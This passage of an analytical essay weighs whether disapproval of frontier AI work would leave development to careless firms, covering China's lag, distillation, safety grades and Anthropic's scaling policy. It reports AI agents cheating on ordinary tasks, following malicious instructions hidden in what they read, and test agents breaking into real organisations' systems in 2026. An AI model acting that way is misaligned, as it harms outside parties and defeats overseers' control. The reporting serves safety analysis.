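These companies could therefore advance the frontier, but it is unclear how much disapproval would slow them. In the worked example with two reckless developers left, the norm lowered the risk only if each one's chance of finishing within ten years fell from 44% to below 34%. If a developer is equally likely to finish in any given year, it would have to slow down by about 28%. It would then lose nearly three years of progress over ten years, whereas losing half its chips once would set it back about three months.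 To slow a developer that much, disapproval would have to keep driving away good researchers or keep holding down the growth of the company's computing power.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

Disapproval in America would have little influence in China. When a reader suggested in 2023 that some government would come to treat AGI as a national security matter, Miller answered that only the United States was then a serious contender, so American companies should stop driving the arms race. Chinese companies have since come much closer. The American think tank SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts the best Chinese model about 26 points behind the best American one on the Epoch index in September 2023. The gap shrank to about 3 points by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's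 Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 158.

Researchers usually convert such gaps into time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. In May 2026, it calculated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

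In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published another estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The Institute tested only cyber-security tasks, though NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented the result as general.

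Some newer estimates of the lag are longer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months. ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch AI's average, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) projected a lag of up to nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying. But *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported that the gap had narrowed to around 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage difference in performance doesn't translate directly into months.

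### Why a short lag does not show that followers could lead

The estimates in months all measure how long ago the leaders reached the followers' present level, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* They do not measure how long the followers would need to reach the leaders' present level, let alone go beyond it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) prefer to ask what the gap would look like if America slowed down. The answer depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and how much comes from America.

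Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. Published research, gossip and the mere knowledge that something works all pull them along by saving them from failed experiments. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced their own within months, some trained with several times less computing power. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

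Open-weight models let developers, including the leading ones, start from somebody else's finished work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer puts questions to one model and trains another on its answers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that companies often do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks such as hard mathematics problems. Distillation can let a follower copy the resulting skill without repeating the trials. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from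 its most powerful one, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. MiniMax, a Chinese company, reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the AI companies' figures for such campaigns, and that the fact that the gap is narrowing doesn't prove that distillation is the cause.

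Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold but probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation cuts about 6.5 months from the 13-month lead that the Americans' extra computing power should give them. ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones at all.

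Chinese developers would therefore go on benefiting as long as one large American company ignored the norm and kept releasing better models. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would have to make further advances themselves. A rough guess based on the Institute's figures is that they would need about 13 months to pass the point where the Americans had stopped, if they relied entirely on their own computing power and improved at the Americans' old pace. What they had already learnt from American models might shorten this to seven months. But they could well improve more slowly than the Americans did, since many of the ideas behind Chinese progress also came from America.

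If the norm's only effect were to delay every developer by a year, the chance in the worked example that somebody builds the system within ten years would fall slightly, from 90% to about 87%. The delay might still be valuable to safety researchers.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about milder slowdowns. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. This suggests that America could slow down without falling behind. It is less reassuring about a norm that made the leaders stop altogether, because the gap lasts only if someone in America is still ahead.

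Disapproval might restrict the spread of ideas more easily than the supply of chips. Researchers publish partly to win their colleagues' respect, and they would publish less about making models more capable if colleagues thought badly of them for it. Developers behind the frontier would then have to work out more for themselves.

### The case that followers could take over

Several researchers think people exaggerate how much China depends on American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation helps a model start reasoning well but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that three distillation campaigns reported by Anthropic had very mixed effects. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China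 both have 'leads' in AI?* that Chinese companies are also making real innovations. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) cites GLM 5.1's cyber-security skills as evidence that distilled models are no longer always inferior.

A shortage of chips also gives Chinese companies a reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek has invented methods that make models cheaper to train and run, and Epoch AI's researchers guess that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train o1. As such methods spread, the cost of building the same capabilities falls each year. It would keep falling even if a norm removed today's leaders, so a company that cannot afford the next step at the frontier now might be able to afford it in a few years.

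Followers can also use AI to speed up their own research, and even a six-month-old model may help a great deal. They would have many chances to succeed because many labs would be trying. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier labs in America and a changing group of dozens of labs in China.

Epoch AI doubts that companies with few chips could overtake those with many. The richer companies can run more experiments, use more AI systems to do research, pay researchers more and copy whatever their rivals publish. The biggest innovations, such as reasoning models and the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, came from OpenAI and Google. But these advantages explain why followers struggle to overtake leaders who are still developing frontier AI. If the leaders withdrew, the remaining developers would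 no longer have to overtake them, though they would probably advance more slowly than the leaders would have done.

China's shortage of chips may not last either. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but is much less sure about the longer run, when China may make more advanced chips of its own. China already has plenty of electricity to run them. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times as much as the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Qian considers this a minor advantage while chips are scarce.

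Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that very low risk would require many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. If he is right, a norm that held only in America would not last long enough to make superintelligence safe, even if Chinese developers took several years to learn to advance the frontier. He concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

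### What would tell the two apart

The two accounts of Chinese progress predict different things.

| Event | If followers depend on leaders | If followers could lead |
|---|---|---|
| American companies block most distillation | The lag grows over the following months | The lag stays about the same |
| American companies keep their best models private | Followers stall near the best public model | Followers keep improving at the usual pace |
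| Somebody invents an important new training method | The inventor is usually a leader | The inventor is often a follower |

American companies have begun to block distillation. Anthropic says its new measures have so far cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, dependence on distillation would be one explanation, but tighter limits on renting chips abroad could have the same effect. If the lag stays the same despite the blocks and the chip limits, that would be good evidence that Chinese developers can keep pace on their own, provided the blocks held. They may not hold, because Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude, and customers can see the code a model writes even when its reasoning is hidden.

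Anthropic held back Mythos for only four months, which is too short to test what happens when leaders keep their models private, especially since other American companies were still releasing theirs. So far the leaders have produced more of the new methods, despite DeepSeek's work on efficiency. In July 2026, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top the Arena leaderboard for coding, which shows that a follower can lead on a particular task. A Chinese model at the top of a broad measure such as the Epoch index would be much stronger evidence that followers could lead overall.

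### Rogue actors

Criminals and terrorists could not advance the frontier at present costs. They can't build a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars, and few of the people who could help them would want to. Miller is right about this, although disapproval is only a small part of the reason.

The developers who remain could still use what others have built. 80,000 Hours notes that most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, and expects China to match any given American model about six months later. Someone with modest resources can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, but making it much more capable is harder. When DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 79.8%, but the version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Public disapproval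 would hardly deter a rogue group, so campaigners would do better to direct it at companies that publish the weights of dangerous models.

Theft could give a rogue group a frontier model immediately, but the stolen model alone would not be enough to build a better one. But if AI systems learn to do most AI research unaided, thieves might need only the model and a great many chips. The main obstacle would then be cloud companies' checks on who rents their chips, which would work best if the law required every cloud company to make them.

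## How much developers differ in care

The objection's third premise is that the developers who stayed would be markedly more dangerous than those who left. In the worked example, if the two careful developers drop out and the two reckless ones carry on at the same pace, the norm raises the risk only if a reckless developer is more than about 1.9 times as likely as a careful one to lose control of its system. Below that ratio, the benefit of having half as many developers outweighs the harm of losing the careful ones. This threshold depends on the example's assumptions, especially that all four developers are equally likely to be first, but it is a rough benchmark for judging real companies.

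Nobody can measure the ratio directly, because no developer has yet built a superintelligence or lost control of one. Researchers can only grade companies on their safety disclosures or test the models the companies sell.

### Grading the companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports and a questionnaire that five of them answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in six areas. The Institute averaged the grades into an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

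| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

A safety framework is a company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The existential safety grade covers a company's plans and research on how to control systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

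The reviewers noted that Anthropic, at the top of the table, had a fairly detailed framework and had promised outside audits. At xAI, near the bottom, they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking the results of danger tests to release decisions. DeepSeek, also near the bottom, had published no framework.

The same three companies led the previous edition, as Fortune (2025) reported, but below them Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The grades are probably good enough to separate the leading three from the rest, but not to show whether xAI is more careful than DeepSeek.

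The grades also allow a crude estimate of how a norm might change the field's average level of care. The five American companies average 1.78 points. If Anthropic alone left the field, the average would fall to 1.57, and if OpenAI and Google DeepMind left as well, it would fall to 0.99. The estimate is crude because a company with half of Anthropic's score isn't necessarily twice as likely to lose control of a system.

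The Institute is also an interested party. Its 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed the Institute's own *Statement on Superintelligence* and whether it answered the Institute's questionnaire. Other indicators, such as watermarks and user privacy, have little to do with losing control of an AI. The experts could weigh the indicators within each area as they liked.

A bigger problem is that the experts could mostly judge only what companies chose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. For example, it could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

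*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and concluded that current frameworks fall short. Lupu (2026) reported for Morningstar in November that the ratings firm Sustainalytics considered Anthropic a high risk on environmental, social and governance grounds. Such ratings estimate how much a company's problems might cost investors, so a company can be rated a high risk and still be more careful than its competitors.

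The existential safety grades are the most relevant to the third premise, and every company's grade is poor. The reviewers called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". If even the best company has no adequate way to control a superintelligence, every company has a high chance of losing control, and the least careful company's chance could easily be less than 1.9 times the most careful one's. Someone who agrees with the reviewers therefore has reason to doubt the objection, even though the reviewers ranked some companies well above others.

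### Testing their models

Independent testers have found large differences in how well companies' safeguards prevent misuse of their models. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no reliable way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

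FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found has a known remedy that other developers already use. The weaker companies could have copied their rivals' defences, so the gap is good evidence of a difference in care. However, the test measured how well a company stops customers from misusing its model. A company could do that well and still lose control of a system that pursued its own aims.

Tests of how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them measure something a little closer to the danger in the worked example. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, gives AI agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat to complete them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists some of the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

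The Google figure is hard to reconcile with the company's third place in the Index, and Google's newer models did much better. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. Google presumably did not become several times more careful in a few months. Differences this large between its models suggest that a cheating rate depends a good deal on the particular model and its training, and that one result is a poor guide to how careful a company is.

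The ranking also changes with the test. When Gray Swan's testers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent had to read, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, following them within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases. Anthropic's models were close behind. An open-weight model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3%. Gray Swan developed some of its newer tests with Nvidia, so this result gives no sign that it favours its partners.

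A model may also score well because its developer trained it on the test questions. Amin Karbasi, an AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking" and that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the questions (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent this.

Across these tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic usually do well and xAI's usually do badly, and the gap is often much larger than a factor of two. These results are the best evidence for the third premise, but they come from models that are not superintelligent. The methods a developer uses to train a chatbot not to cheat may fail on a system clever enough to hide its cheating, and the developer's advantage over a less careful rival could then mostly disappear.

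### Who accepted limits and who kept them

A developer's willingness to accept voluntary limits might also show how careful it is. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk that the company considered intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

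In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said that other parts would harm innovation.

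On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83*, they agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team oversee that monitoring, bring in outside assessors, and have a board committee receive reports from both the team and the assessors. *AISN #83* judged that these commitments went little further than what frontier companies had already promised.

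The table lists the companies in the order of their grades in the Index.

| Company | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code (2025) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Z.ai | Signed, as Zhipu AI | Did not sign | Not American |
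| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not American |
| xAI | Signed | Signed one chapter | Signed |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not American |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | Not American |

Signatures are a poor measure of care. The three best-graded companies signed everything open to them, but so did Mistral, which came last. Mistral is a French company that sells mainly in Europe, so it has good commercial reasons to sign a European code. Meta refused that code and still earned a better grade for its safety framework than xAI, which had signed the relevant chapter, or Mistral, which had signed the whole code. Signing the accord doesn't distinguish careful American developers from reckless ones, because every American company in the Index signed it.

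The companies' actions after signing are more informative, and the better-graded companies did behave better on this promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and Meta published one just before the Paris summit. xAI published a draft in time, missed its own deadline for finishing it and released the final version that August. By June 2026, more than a year after the summit deadline, Z.ai had still not published one, and the Future of Life Institute was urging Mistral to publish a full one.

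They did much worse on promises that could have made them fall behind competitors. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

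Publishing a document does little to slow a company down or reduce its revenue. The leading companies look clearly more careful than the others on promises of this kind, but the difference is much less clear on promises that would significantly slow them down or reduce their revenue.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the companies with the best grades had some of the most alarming accidents. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it had supposedly isolated from one another. In July some of the agents attacked Hugging Face for days, and OpenAI did not realise they were responsible until after Hugging Face had raised the alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

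Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed accidents of its own. Three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. Some of these tests dated back to April. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. Google has also reported hacking incidents, according to Common Dreams.

The Index's experts gave Anthropic the best overall grade of the nine companies, though its models may already have been breaking into outside systems. Anthropic had run its April tests before the grading, but the experts could not take them into account because the company had not yet disclosed what happened. This is the clearest example of how little a ranking based on public documents can show about what happens inside a laboratory.

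In these incidents, an AI system did something its makers had not authorised, and they did not stop it in time. A permanent loss of control would be the same general type of failure, though far more serious than these incidents, in which nobody died. If the most careful developers have such failures with present-day agents, it is hard to believe that their chance of losing control of a superintelligence is as low as the 5% in the worked example. With that figure at 15% and reckless developers still at 20%, a norm that removed the careful developers lowered the risk in the example.

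Some insiders draw a similar conclusion. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep developing at full speed for much longer, Axios reported. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly".

The incidents don't show, though, that OpenAI and Anthropic are as reckless as anyone else. Their agents are among the most capable, so they are better able to break into systems. Both companies also run many tests of hacking ability, which gives their agents more opportunities to go wrong, and both told the public what had happened. A developer that tested less and disclosed less could have had similar accidents without outsiders hearing of them. Knowing how many such accidents each company has had for a given amount of use would settle the matter,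 but nobody has published those figures.

The companies' responses are also evidence of care. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack and lost some time by doing so. A developer that carried on as before after the same accident would be more dangerous than OpenAI. The incidents make the careful developers look more dangerous than their grades suggest, but they are very weak evidence of how dangerous the reckless ones are.

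### Recklessness as a response to rivals

A developer may cut corners because of its situation, for example because it is losing to competitors or because its closest rival has just cut a corner. If so, a norm against frontier development would affect how careful the remaining developers are by changing the competition they face. The objection that a norm would leave the field to the least careful developers leaves out this effect, because it treats recklessness as part of a developer's character.

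Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this with a game, described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each played a technology company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice, and then saw it.

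A Safe move advanced a player one step, and an Unsafe move one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also brought higher immediate earnings. The table shows what a player earned in a round.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, or both players shared it if they were level. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

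The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not play Unsafe any less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They did play it less often in both of those groups than in a 10% group that the researchers added later. A person's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, also did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

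The payoffs may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each earns 9 for the rounds and 50 for half the prize, or 59 in total. If one plays Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4. Even at the maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is still about 99. A player who trusted the other to stay safe could therefore gain a great deal by playing Unsafe once.

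The strongest other pattern the researchers found was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. The researchers suggest that playing Safe becomes a disadvantage once a competitor is gaining speed, so one player's Unsafe move can lead the other to play Unsafe too.

The effect in the experiment's title is much weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step that a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one of the two fullest analyses. That result was barely statistically significant, and the result in the other analysis was not significant. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had not, being ahead went with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence that people cut corners when their rivals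 do than that falling behind drives unsafe development.

The researchers did not predict that finding, and they warn against treating it as causal because each move depended on everything earlier in the game. The setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas a real catastrophe would hurt everyone. Real executives, who spend years on such decisions and answer to boards and governments, may also behave differently from people playing a short online game. The Future of Life Institute funded one of the two researchers, though its campaign would have benefited more if their failed predictions had been right.

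If real developers behave like the players, a norm would affect which of the remaining developers hurry, as well as which developers remain. If two careful leaders withdraw, a company that trailed them may now be level with one other company and have a realistic chance of winning for the first time. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer rivals usually makes a team more careful. The experiment suggests an opposite effect, because a careful developer's restraint may encourage restraint in others, and if the careful developers leave, each remaining developer sees only reckless rivals.

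In the worked example, removing the two careful developers raised the risk from 11.25% to 13.7% when the other two carried on as before, but lowered it when they took more care. If they became more reckless, so that their chance of losing control rose from 20% to 25%, the risk would be about 17%. So whether the norm helps could depend on how the remaining developers react. That reaction can't be predicted from the experiment, because every race in it had exactly two players.

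The record of AI companies suggests that both character and circumstances matter. Four companies weakened their pledges to pause during the same period of fierce competition, and some of them cited competitors, which suggests that circumstances influenced them. But xAI faces much the same competition as Anthropic and has done far less about safety, so competition alone cannot explain how careful a company is. Government matters too. The Future of Life Institute thought that the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation, so those companies' conduct could change with the law even if their managers' attitudes did not.

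### Whether care costs speed

Some people who worry about AI think that careful developers will lose the race even without a norm. They reason that only careful companies adopt safety measures when no law requires them. Testing models and fixing those that fail delays their release, and careful companies may also turn down profitable contracts. Their reckless competitors release sooner, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, so a small lead grows until the careful companies hardly matter.

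If correct, this argument would weaken the objection, because a norm cannot do much harm by driving out developers who were about to fall behind anyway. When the careful developers trailed the field in the worked example, a much smaller cut in the chance of anyone building the system was enough for the norm to help. People who believe that care slows developers down a lot should therefore worry less about losing careful developers and more about the lack of rules that bind everyone.

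The record so far does not fit the argument very well. Anthropic, the company with the best safety grade, has grown very fast. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion that month, although Axios later reported, citing unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. At the end of September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. xAI and Mistral, which both failed the Institute's assessment, have not overtaken the more careful companies.

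Some safety work probably helps a company sell its models. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants one that does the job without cheating and ignores malicious instructions hidden in an email. This kind of reliability may be part of why Anthropic has done so well, though its models' programming skills are at least as plausible an explanation.

Success may also lead to care, instead of the other way round. A company with plenty of money and a lead of several months can pay for a safety team and take the time for longer tests, whereas a struggling one may feel that it can do neither. The three companies with the best grades are also among the richest and most advanced, as we would expect if this were true. If so, a company that took over the lead after the others had left might become more careful, but only once it felt secure in its lead.

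Other kinds of care do lose developers money and time. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It also gave up part of its lead by holding back Mythos for four months. Anthropic succeeded despite these losses, but we can't tell from one company's success whether it would have grown even faster with less care. Its researchers may simply have been good enough to make up for the delays.

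It is also unclear how far this record applies to the decisions that matter most. Training a model to follow instructions can pay for itself, but a company earns no revenue by refusing to build a more powerful model that nobody knows how to control. Anthropic's success is good evidence that a company can stay at the frontier while taking moderate precautions, but very weak evidence that it could stay there if it held off building more powerful models for several years.

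## The laboratories' reasons for staying at the frontier

People who feared what AI might do in the wrong hands founded several of the companies that now build it. They justified building it themselves by arguing that if careful people stayed away, less careful people would do the work. Their argument resembles the objection to the norm.

### How the founders explained themselves

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known AI laboratory, in 2014. Altman proposed a project run through some kind of non-profit, so that the technology would belong to the world, and said the project would support all regulation.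 He and Musk launched OpenAI with several others that December. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI also argued that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough for it to address AGI's effects on society, so it had to be at the cutting edge itself. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

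This promise follows naturally from Altman's email, because someone who builds AI only to keep it out of careless hands has no reason to keep competing when a careful developer is about to succeed. But OpenAI decides which projects count as careful, and the promise does not cover a rival that is only level with it. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's leaders were talking about the arrival of AGI and the AI Safety Index had rated Anthropic safer than OpenAI, but the two companies were still competing.

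Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic argued that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that many of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. It also argued that some safety methods worked only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, which a weak model does badly. Anthropic concluded that safety researchers needed frontier models, and therefore an organisation that could build them and would put safety first. It admitted that such an organisation might speed up the field. It said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

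*Core Views* also described how Anthropic might be wrong. In its pessimistic scenario, making advanced AI safe is impossible. Anthropic's job would then be to collect evidence of this and warn the world, so that governments and others could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. He said at its launch that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. He thought an extremely curious, truth-seeking AI would be the safest. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has sounded more regretful. He told the Guardian in 2025 that, if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and solved more scientific problems first. His remark is better evidence that he was under pressure than that he was right to give in to it.

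### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

The policy specified the safeguards that each dangerous ability required. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon. A model that reached it had to be well protected against persistent misuse and against theft by criminals and other attackers without state backing. If these safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use stopgaps that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete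 its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the security measures were in place.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also admit how dangerous AI had become and press the American government to act. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency. They work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but wrote in their own names.

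Anthropic introduced the safeguards for the weapons threshold in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. The next safeguards looked much harder. If a model could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic would have to protect it from thieves working for foreign governments. Holden Karnofsky, who had warned in 2023 about a partial pause, had by then joined Anthropic to work on the policy. He saw no plausible way to protect a model that well in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down nearly as much. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years.

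### What replaced the promise

Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

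The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in the first group and moved protection against state-backed thieves to the second. It now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. Anthropic could conclude in such a report that the industry's risks were unacceptable and still carry on.

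It would still hold back in some circumstances, depending on its competitors. A "highly capable" model here means roughly one that could do the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
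| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do | Yes, until it has caught up with them |
| A competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

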